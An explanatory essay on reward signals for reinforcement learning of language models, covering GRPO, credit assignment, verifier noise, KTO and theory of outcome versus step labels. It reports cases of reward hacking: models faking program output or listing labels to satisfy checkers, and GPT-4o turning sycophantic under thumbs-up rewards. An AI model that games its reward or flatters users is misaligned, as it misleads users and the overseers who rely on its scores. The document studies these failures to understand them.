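# Are Good/Bad Labels or Process Signals Enough for Dense Reward Training of Language Models?

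## What makes a training signal dense, and what would make it robust?

A large language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and the attempt is scored by a program, a person or another model. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This second stage produced chat assistants and the "reasoning" models that work through a mathematics problem for thousands of tokens before they answer.

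The score usually covers the whole attempt and records, for example, whether the final answer matches the reference or the program passes its tests. A good/bad score of this kind is an outcome label. A dense reward can give different credit to different steps or tokens within one attempt, as when a teacher marks the third line of a proof wrong. Researchers get dense rewards either by working backwards from outcome labels or by judging the steps directly. Density alone does not ensure that a reward stays reliable once a model trains against it.

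### The policy gradient

The model in training is the policy: a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. One complete answer sampled from the policy is a rollout, and the number that scores it is the reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, builds a whole family of algorithms on one short expression, which in its most common form reads:

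Δθ ∝ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, aₜ is the next token, and π is the probability the policy gave that token. The factor ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights θ to make the token more likely. The multiplier Aₜ, called the advantage, measures how much better the choice was than the policy's average. If Aₜ is positive, the update makes the token more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. If it is zero, the token adds nothing to the update. Using the advantage instead of the reward itself subtracts a baseline, which makes the update much less noisy without changing its expected value.

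Most of the methods in this field differ in how they fill in Aₜ.

### GRPO, with a worked group

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older standard algorithm, uses a second model to predict the eventual reward at every token and takes that prediction as its baseline. The second model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources. The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of those answers is the baseline.

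If two of eight rollouts on one question are correct, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so all 3,000 tokens of a 3,000-token wrong answer get −0.25, including those in its good ideas and its punctuation.

The original formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.433, which turns the two figures into about +1.73 and −0.58. If only one rollout in eight succeeds, the standard deviation is smaller and the lone success gets about +2.65. The division therefore gives more weight to questions with nearly uniform results. Some variants drop it for this reason, but Lambert notes that the questions that lose weight may be the hardest ones, where a rare success is most valuable.

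If all eight rollouts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight succeed. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, and one that solves it one time in a hundred will do so 92% of the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the region of near-zero success the dead zone. Plain GRPO found a correct answer within sixteen attempts on only about 35% of the paper's hard problems.

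Uniform groups also occur on easier problems. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four rollouts while a nine-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In 69% of the groups, all four rollouts had the same result, so the model learned nothing from them. This figure comes from one run with one random seed, and groups larger than four would lower it.

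### The credit assignment problem

Groups with mixed results do produce an update, but a blunt one. Suppose a baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells three quarters of them at $0.50 each, and spends $15 on flour. What is the profit? A model writes five steps:

1. 12 × 8 = 96 rolls.
2. Three quarters of 96 is 72 rolls sold.
3. 72 × $0.50 = $34.
4. $34 − $15 = $19.
5. The profit is $19.

Step 3 is wrong (it should be $36, and the profit $21). If this is one of the six failures in the group above, GRPO gives all five steps −0.25, so training makes the model a little less likely to multiply 12 by 8 correctly.

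Working out which parts of an answer caused its success or failure is the credit assignment problem. The value of a partial answer is the probability that the policy, continuing from that point, ends up correct. In principle, the credit due to a step is the value after it minus the value before it. With invented but plausible figures, the value might start at 0.25, rise to 0.30 and 0.40 over the two sound steps, drop to 0.05 at the slip (the model might still correct it), and end at 0.02 and then 0. The credits are +0.05, +0.10, −0.35, −0.03 and −0.02. They add up to −0.25, which in this example GRPO assigns to every token instead of dividing it among the steps.

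This makes the outcome-based update noisy, but not wrong. Correct openings also occur in rollouts that succeed, so over enough samples the undeserved penalties tend to cancel out. The number of samples needed grows with the length of the rollout. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, reports lengths of about 500 tokens for a grade-school problem, an average of about 23,000 for the model DeepSeek-R1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, and about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns for agents in one software-repair set-up. If a run of 64 turns fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

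Zhang defines a step's credit as the difference in average reward between continuing from that step and continuing from an alternative, with everything before the step held fixed. The result depends on which alternative we choose and which model writes the continuations. A stronger model taking over after step 3 would often catch the $34 error, so the error would lower the average reward less. We therefore have to specify what a step score estimates before we can judge whether it is accurate.

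### Outcome and process

Researchers usually divide training signals into outcome and process signals. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome-based supervision as covering the final result and process-based supervision as covering each step of the reasoning, including the last. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels on whole answers to predict whether an answer is correct, while a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on steps to score each step.

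Step labels don't quite solve credit assignment by themselves, because an algorithm still has to turn them into advantages. *DeepSeekMath* describes a process version of GRPO that normalizes all the step scores in a group, then gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step to the end. If steps 1 and 2 in the baker example are marked right, steps 3 to 5 are marked wrong, and half of all steps in the group are right, the normalized scores are +1 and −1. The advantages for the five steps are then −1, −2, −3, −2 and −1. Step 3, which contains the slip, correctly gets the lowest advantage, but step 2, which is sound, gets −2, the same as step 4. Summing has a rationale, since an early step should share the credit or blame for what it leads to, but here it lowers the probability of two correct steps even though every label is accurate.

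### Three properties that "dense" runs together

"Process signal" and "dense reward" are often used as synonyms, and both suggest a rich, precise signal. The terms cover three separate properties. The first is what the signal applies to, which can be the whole answer, a step or a token. The second is how much information it carries, from one bit to a number to a sentence. The third is what it is based on, either a fact that a program has checked or the judgement of a person or a trained model.

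| Signal | Attaches to | Carries | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a reference answer | Whole answer | Right or wrong | A program's check |
| Thumbs up or down | Whole answer | Good or bad | A user's opinion |
| Preference model's score | Whole answer | A number | A learned judgement |
| Annotator's step labels | Each step | Right or wrong | A person's reading |
| PRM score | Each step | A number | A learned judgement |
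| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | Each token | A number | An exact calculation |
| Compiler error | A line of code | A sentence | A program's check |
| Written critique | Any passage | Sentences | A learned or human judgement |

Strictly, only the first property makes a reward dense, and it is easy to achieve. Assigning a random number to every token would produce a dense reward. The drift penalty in the table is a more realistic example. It varies from token to token and is computed exactly, but it contains no information about which token solved the problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) therefore warns against confusing such token-level terms with credit assignment.

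Process signals have less of an advantage on the second property than their reputation suggests, because most step labels are also good/bad labels. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, then marked every step before it correct and every step from it onwards incorrect. That yielded 9,856 binary labels on 1,560 solutions, which is at most about six bits per solution. The true figure is lower because the position of the first mistake determines all the labels. Other datasets add a third option, neutral. Lambert points out that these labels usually record whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily mean that the solution is on the right path. For example, a step that restates the question is correct but brings the solution no closer to an answer.

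An outcome reward model (ORM) can produce dense scores from sparse supervision. In a common design, it outputs a probability at every token, but during training every token of an answer gets the same label, copied from the final result. The human or programmatic input is therefore still one bit per answer.

A signal's robustness depends mostly on what the signal is based on. *VeriGate* (2026) states the common view that outcome rewards are sparse but reliable where the verifier is trustworthy, while process rewards are denser but come from learned models that can be biased, miscalibrated or open to exploitation. *GEAR* (2026) adds that step and token signals tend to need expensive annotation or to be noisy. This seems a fair description of current practice, but nothing in the definitions requires a denser signal to be less reliable. A compiler error, for example, is both local and checked.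 The pattern arises because in mathematics and code, programs can easily check results, but few can check informal reasoning. Outside those fields, even the whole-answer score is a judgement. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how rubrics split the quality of an open-ended answer into explicit criteria, each graded by a language model, which makes the score depend strongly on the grader.

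### Reward hacking

Training a model against a score reinforces whatever behavior raises the score. Usually that behavior is doing the task better, at least at first. Raising the score without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It treats the score as a proxy for the true reward and calls the pair hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. In its example, the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about three rooms, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would prefer the latter. Across all possible stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant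 or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Nearly every usable score is therefore hackable, so the definition cannot separate good signals from bad ones in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more workable definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one of the paper's cases, average vehicle speed is a proxy for short commuting times. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, but training a policy to optimize speed changes the driving so that the correlation breaks and commutes get worse.

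Checked outcomes can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes every score as a lossy compression that gives many different behaviours the same mark. If the grader reads only the last line, a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented working both score 1. The grader verifies the answer correctly, but a correct answer is only a proxy for sound reasoning. With learned step scores, a policy can collect credit for steps that look right but achieve nothing.

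### Four tests of sufficiency

A signal that is enough to train a model well would pass four tests, which partly conflict with one another.

1. It gives informative credit within an answer. Different steps must get different credit, and the differences must follow what the steps did for the result. By this test GRPO with outcome labels fails on any single rollout, and a per-token drift penalty fails as well.

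2. The score and true quality rise together for as long as training lasts. This is stricter than the absence of hacking in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues: a run that improves, peaks and slides halfway back still beats its base policy, but the signal stopped being a guide at the peak. Checking it takes a measure of quality that training does not touch. The training curve won't do, as Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on small-budget training, found in a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. It also takes a decision about what quality is. Uesato and colleagues report final-answer errors separately from trace errors, meaning correct answers with at least one wrong step on the way.

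3. The gains carry over to unseen problems. *DeepSeekMath* offers a modest example. Its reinforcement learning used only questions related to GSM8K and a harder set called MATH, yet the model improved on every other benchmark in the evaluation, Chinese ones included. That is transfer within school and competition mathematics, which is well short of transfer to other kinds of work.

4. Learning can start where the model rarely succeeds. Here the dead zone is the obstacle. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of training problems on which every rollout failed and found that it correlated at −0.86 with relative test performance. Some of that is bound to be circular, because a weaker model both fails more training problems and scores lower on tests. But the arithmetic of the all-zero group needs no correlation to support it.

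Some methods get around the fourth test without changing the signal. *Max Out GRPO Signal* puts the start of a reference solution in the prompt and lets the policy finish it, adjusting the prefix length until some rollouts succeed and some fail. The final label is still one bit, but the policy starts from a different point, and the method needs a worked solution for every problem it helps with.

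## How far does one good/bad label per answer go?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model whose first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had learned from little more than outcome labels (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Training started from a base model that had only learned to predict text, with no worked solutions to imitate. A program compared each final answer with a reference or ran the code against test cases, and a second reward checked that the reasoning sat between the required tags. Nothing rewarded the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use learned outcome or process reward models in this training because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking.

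The model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Training took 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. At one bit per rollout, the correctness labels amount to at most two thirds of a megabyte. With that feedback, the model learned to write much longer answers, check its own steps and try another approach when one failed.

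The competition suits this kind of training because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses and grading errors are both rare. But the labels didn't specify how the reasoning should be written, and R1-Zero's was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore added thousands of example conversations and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

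Outcome-only training has since become routine. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, describes it as the basis of most open reasoning models. It also works on a small scale. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on only 374 short Python problems. The reward was the share of three unit tests that the program passed. The average score on 90 held-out problems rose from 0.49 to a peak of 0.90.

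Even so, a pass/fail label can need some adjustment. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) trained on competitive programming, where a correct solution just under the length limit got full reward and one just over it got none. Drawing the limit at random made the expected reward fall gradually with length, and performance then improved faster with scale.

### What GRPO maximizes

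Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, changes what training maximizes. Let p be the policy's success rate on a question and r the reward, 1 or 0. In a large group the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Two lines give the average update:

E[(r − p) · ∇ log π] / √(p(1−p)) = ∇p / √(p(1−p))

∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

The numerator simplifies because r · ∇ log π averages to ∇p, while ∇ log π alone averages to zero. The rest follows from the chain rule, since the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1−p)). Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, call 2 arcsin √p the utility that GRPO implicitly assigns to a success rate. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives that without the division, training maximizes the plain average success rate.

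The utility curve has a slope of 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. Going from 1% to 2% on a hard question adds roughly four times as much utility as going from 50% to 51% on a question of medium difficulty. The curve is symmetric, so going from 98% to 99% on an easy question adds as much as going from 1% to 2% on a hard one. Giving hard questions this extra weight seems sensible, but giving it to nearly solved ones is harder to justify.

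The effect is smaller in practice because groups are small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the arcsine is the large-group limit of an exact result, in which each group's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. For groups of eight, that result gives an effective slope of about 2.6 at a 1% success rate and 1.9 at 50%. At 1%, most groups contain only failures, so their standard deviation is zero and they produce no update.

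With or without the division, the objective depends only on p, the probability of a correct answer. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) concludes that GRPO optimizes a monotone rescaling of p. Two policies that are right equally often therefore score the same, however they reach their answers.

### Questions the model almost never solves

A question that the policy never solves produces no update, even though the arcsine curve is infinitely steep at p = 0. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training as a competition between good and bad answers to one question, and in its equations a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero. A real policy uses the same weights for every question, so training on easier questions may raise the success rate on a hard one above zero.

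*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) measured how much the result of training depends on how often a model already produces the rewarded output. The researchers rewarded several models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time before training did so 99.9% of the time afterwards. Another went from 0.48% to 10%, and a third from 0.31% to 0.71%. These models differ in size and generation, but the researchers also varied the starting rate within a single model. They raised the 0.48% model to 14% by showing it the quotation, and the same reward then took it to 98.7%. Models that started at 0% did not improve.

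They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on one AIME problem, which it solved 3.9% of the time. A binary reward raised this to 10.2%. A dense reward, in which a language model gave partial credit for up to five milestones in a known solution, raised it to 92.2%. The dead zone therefore comes from the reward, not from reinforcement learning in general. But the milestones came from a solution to that one problem, so the experiment leaves open whether anyone can build such rewards for thousands of problems. Even with the dense reward, a version of the model that the researchers had trained away from the correct answer never reached it, although it collected more partial credit as training went on.

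### Equal credit and unsound reasoning

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when GRPO gives every token equal credit. The researchers trained small models to add and subtract decimals, with a verifier rigged to accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code and make up the program's output, although it could have inserted the word and kept doing the sums. Gupta and Joshi give the final success rate as 0.6%, against 85.6% with an accurate verifier. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and then mostly reasoned as usual, and success levelled off at 64.3%.

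In both cases one word earned the reward, but the update also raised the probability of the rest of the answer. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how common a trigger was before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. We would expect this if habits get credit for appearing in the same answer as the trigger.

An accurate checker can reward bad reasoning too. In one inductive-logic benchmark, a model must find a rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the answer gives the right labels. Gupta and Joshi report that, on up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model trained with outcome rewards listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. In a training run with this checker, the score began to diverge from true performance at about step 250. A stricter checker that did not reward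 this shortcut kept the gap near zero.

Sometimes the reasoning disappears altogether. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model for picking the better of two research ideas and for using the right format. Late in training, its answers grew very long and its rewards fell. The answers then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to state the choice in the required format, and the rewards recovered to about their earlier level. The model picked winners about as well as before, so this is a failure only if the reasoning was also meant to explain the forecast.

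### How many wrong labels can training tolerate?

Real checkers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Rad and colleagues combine the two error rates in one number, J, which is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and about 0.50 for the language model. If errors are random, the model should learn more slowly as J falls, stop learning at zero and get worse below zero. In their runs on Python problems, the switch from improving to getting worse came at zero, as predicted. In theory, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, but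 noisy labels led to lower scores when the amount of training was fixed. At a J of 0.3, Gupta and Joshi record final scores of 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean labels.

According to this theory, a checker can make a great many errors and still be useful if the errors are random. Three groups tested this by training with a known share of wrong labels. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the reward of every answer to randomly chosen mathematics questions, using PPO instead of GRPO. Plesner and colleagues reversed rewards in the same way for code, and also tried reversing the rewards of single answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put wrong answers in the answer key.

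| Experiment | Fault in the labels | Share | Result against clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Reward reversed for all answers to a question | 40% | 72.0% against 75.9% |
| Lv and colleagues | Same | 50% | Training fails |
| Plesner and colleagues | Same, redrawn at each encounter | 20% | Less than 1 point lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | Same, redrawn at each encounter | 30% | 2 points lower |
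| Plesner and colleagues | Reward reversed for single answers | 10% | About 4 points lower at the peak |
| Zhu and Kang | Key holds the model's own wrong answers | 10% | 1.5 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Same | 100% | 9.8 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in database queries | 62% | 5.7% to 12.1% lower |

Reversing a whole group does little harm when fewer than half the groups are reversed, because the average update still points the right way. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A. At 30% the average update keeps 40% of its strength, and at 50% it is zero. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the reversals each time a question came up, so no question had a permanently wrong label. Their tolerance figures are less precise than they look, since the 95% interval at 20% noise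 runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

Lv and colleagues reversed the labels for whole questions because they expected errors on single answers to matter even less. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite, though they ran most settings only once or twice. GRPO learns only from comparing the answers within a group, and errors on single answers disturb that comparison.

A wrong answer key is worse because the same mistake comes back at every pass. The errors in Zhu and Kang's mathematics data were also ones the model was already inclined to make, so it collected 149% more reward on the wrong key than on the correct one, and training reinforced those mistakes. They found no safe level of noise. At 50% noise, five modified algorithms, including one designed to correct for label noise, all stayed at least three points below plain GRPO with clean labels. They attribute the more hopeful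 results of earlier work to a supposedly all-wrong dataset in which at least 16% of the labels were correct. Finally, they tested ordinary human errors by checking 600 database questions from a public training set. They found 372 wrong reference queries, and training on the corrected version produced better models at every size they tried.

It is unclear how much of the tolerance comes from the labels. Lv and colleagues also rewarded their model for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answer, and it briefly reached 70.2% on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi describe a result in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. When Clay and colleagues gave a different model random rewards on a hundred mathematics questions, its score on grade-school problems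 fell from 86% to about 32%. Some of the robustness in the table may therefore be specific to models that could already do the mathematics and only needed to learn a suitable style of answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker reasoner, collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed.

Verifier errors do the most harm when the policy can learn to cause them. In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted sums that were merely close to the right answer. By about step 50, nearly every rollout earned the reward, and learning stalled. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start but the final result was worse, so an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to how training will turn out. Wrongful rejections did less harm. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to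 answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual, though later.

Real checkers may be harder to cheat than the rigged verifiers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors already present in a widely used set of Python tests. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the reward in training by about eight points but barely affected accuracy on held-out problems. The policy got credit for some wrong programs without learning to produce more of them.

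### When the label is an opinion

Outside mathematics and code, where most labels are opinions, training used to require pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, but a thumbs-up in a chat window arrives on its own. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early method for learning from such single ratings. It compares two quantities:

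R = log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

z = the policy's average drift from the reference model

Here π_ref is the model before this training, so R measures how much more likely the answer has become. A good answer has the value σ(β(R − z)) and a bad one σ(β(z − R)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and β sets its steepness. Training raises these values, which pushes R above z for answers rated good and below z for those rated bad. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which here is z. Good and bad ratings have separate weights, so the method can handle data with many more of one than the other.

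Because the curve flattens at both ends, an answer whose label strongly contradicts the policy has little influence on training. This gives some protection against mislabelled data, but it also weakens the influence of correct answers to which the policy assigns very low probability. KTO doesn't help with credit assignment, since R covers the whole answer and every token in it gets the same training signal.

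DeepSeek individually labeled model responses to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe and trained a reward model to tell the two apart. It trained a second reward model, for helpfulness, on pairs of responses. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the last stage of reinforcement learning used rewards for checked answers throughout its 1,700 steps but added preference-based rewards only for the final 400, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

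If a program that checks answers accepts $19 as the baker's profit, it has made an error that someone can find and fix. A thumbs-up is an opinion, so a user who gives one to a flattering reply has made no error if they liked it. More ratings will average out individual taste, but they can't correct a bias that most users share. When the goal is good advice, accepting an answer that pleases and misleads is a wrongful acceptance of the kind that a policy can learn to cause. A thumbs-down also doesn't show whether the facts, the tone or the length was at fault, which a written comment could.

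This happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company thinks they probably amplified the sycophancy.

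OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings, combined with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI had seen memory make the problem worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Its account includes no comparison run without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

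The checks before release had a similar weakness. The model did well on the usual automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users, but such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and preferences, so they were unlikely to reveal a fault in the ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

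OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It kept using user ratings. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still an opinion, but users form it after they have had time to see how the advice turned out.

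## In theory, do step labels contain anything that outcome labels lack?

Labelling every step of a solution takes a person much longer than checking only the last line. The extra work is worthwhile only if step labels give a learner something that a reasonable number of outcome labels would not. Theorists compare the two by counting how many labelled attempts a learning method needs with each. That number depends on whether the attempts already exist or the learner has to find them, and on how the outcome label relates to the steps.

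### Recovering step rewards from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies learning from a fixed set of n attempts, each H steps long, made by an older policy. Every step has a true reward, and the rewards in an attempt add up to a total R between 0 and 1. With process labels the learner sees each step's reward, and with outcome labels it sees only R.

To learn from totals, the method looks for a model r̂ of the step rewards whose predictions add up to the observed totals:

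minimize Σ (r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R)²

The outer sum runs over half of the attempts. The method then uses r̂ to fill in step rewards for the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm that expects process labels. If the learner uses r̂ to estimate how well a new policy would do, the error is at most of the order of

√(H³ · C · log(M/δ) / n)

Here M is the number of candidate reward models, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and C is the coverage, explained below. Ignoring the logarithm, reaching an error of ε takes about H³C/ε² attempts. With process labels, the worst case still takes at least C/ε² attempts, so using outcome labels multiplies the number of attempts by at most a power of H. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reduces that multiplier to a single factor of H. For 20 steps, this means roughly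 20 times as many attempts, whereas an exponential factor of 2²⁰ would mean about a million times as many.

Coverage measures how well the old attempts represent what the new policy would do. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and the old policy chose between them with equal probability while the new one always picks the first. The old policy produced the new policy's sequence once in 1,024 attempts on average, so the new policy produces it 1,024 times as often. But if step 7 presents the same situation regardless of earlier choices, half of the old attempts show the first option there, and the ratio at that step is only 2. C is the largest of these step-by-step ratios.

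A total belongs to a whole sequence, so one might expect learning from totals to depend on the 1,024. The central result of Jia and colleagues, the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma, replaces it with the 2. Let f be the error in the predicted total of an attempt. Up to constants and logarithms,

average of f² under the new policy ≤ H³ · C · average of f² under the old policy

However, errors on individual steps can cancel. Suppose r̂ overrates step 1 by 0.3 and underrates step 2 by 0.3. Its totals are right, but a new policy might take the overrated step and avoid the underrated one. The proof rules this out for any situation that the old attempts reached often. What happens after such a situation does not depend on how the policy got there, so the data contain many pairings of beginnings and endings. If the error varied among the beginnings, some pairings would have badly wrong totals,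 and r̂ would have fit the data poorly. All beginnings that lead to the same situation must therefore have nearly the same error, and all endings nearly the opposite one, so a new pairing still gives a correct total. This fails only in situations that are rare in the data, and the new policy visits those at most C times as often as the old attempts did.

The learner can thus pick a good policy without learning how much reward each step contributed. In the baker problem, r̂ could attribute the $19 to the wrong line and still predict every total reward correctly. Locating the mistake would still require step labels.

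### Labels that are not sums

A good/bad label on a chain of reasoning is rarely a sum of step rewards, since the answer is often right only if every step is right. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves that for such all-or-nothing objectives the number of attempts needed can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, and notes that mathematical reasoning with step verifiers has this form.

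For example, suppose each of 20 steps has one right and one wrong option, and the old policy guessed. About one attempt in a million gets every step right, and the rest are all labeled "wrong", whether they contain one mistake or twenty. If each step were labeled on its own, a single attempt would reveal all 20 right options. The outcome can still be written as a sum of step rewards, with a reward of 1 at the last step if no mistake has occurred. But the old policy almost never reached the last step without a mistake, so its data cover that situation poorly, and the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

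Reducing a total reward to a yes or no also makes learning harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) divides an attempt into m segments and gives each one a random binary label. The higher the segment's total, the more likely the label is to be "good". This probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at high totals, so good and excellent segments get nearly the same labels. The paper proves that the reward lost while learning must include a factor of about exp(H·r_max/2m), where r_max is the largest reward for one step. If H·r_max is 20, the factor is about 22,000 with one label for the whole attempt and about 12 with four labels. In this setting, a few intermediate labels remove most of the added loss without anyone having to judge each step.

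### When the learner has to explore

A model in reinforcement learning produces its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm for this case that sees only noisy totals. It keeps every combination of step rewards and future values that roughly fits the data so far, acts on the most optimistic one, and so either does well or learns that it was wrong. Up to logarithms and a term for the size of the model class, it needs about

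C_cov · H³ / ε²

attempts to come within ε of the best policy. C_cov, the coverability, is the coverage that the best imaginable data set would have, so it describes the problem and not the data. If C_cov is moderate, outcome labels again cost only about one factor of H more than step labels.

The same paper contains a problem where step labels are exponentially better. The learner has to find a hidden arrow v in d dimensions among a long list of candidates. It names an arrow a, and x measures how closely a points in the direction of v. The two steps then pay

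step 1: (1 + x + bonus) / 3

step 2: (1 − x) / 3

where the bonus is ⅓ if a is exactly v and 0 otherwise. The total is (2 + bonus)/3, because x cancels. A learner who sees only totals gets an average of ⅔ for every wrong guess, however close, and has to try the candidates one by one. With step labels, the second payment reveals x, which works like "warmer" and "colder" in a children's game. About d²/ε² attempts are then enough. With 200 dimensions the list can hold some 4 × 10¹⁷ candidates, while d²/ε² is 4 million for an ε of 0.1. This does not contradict the upper bound, since C_cov here is about as large as the list.

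The problem is contrived, because the informative part of the step rewards cancels exactly, but it proves that the two kinds of label are not always equivalent.

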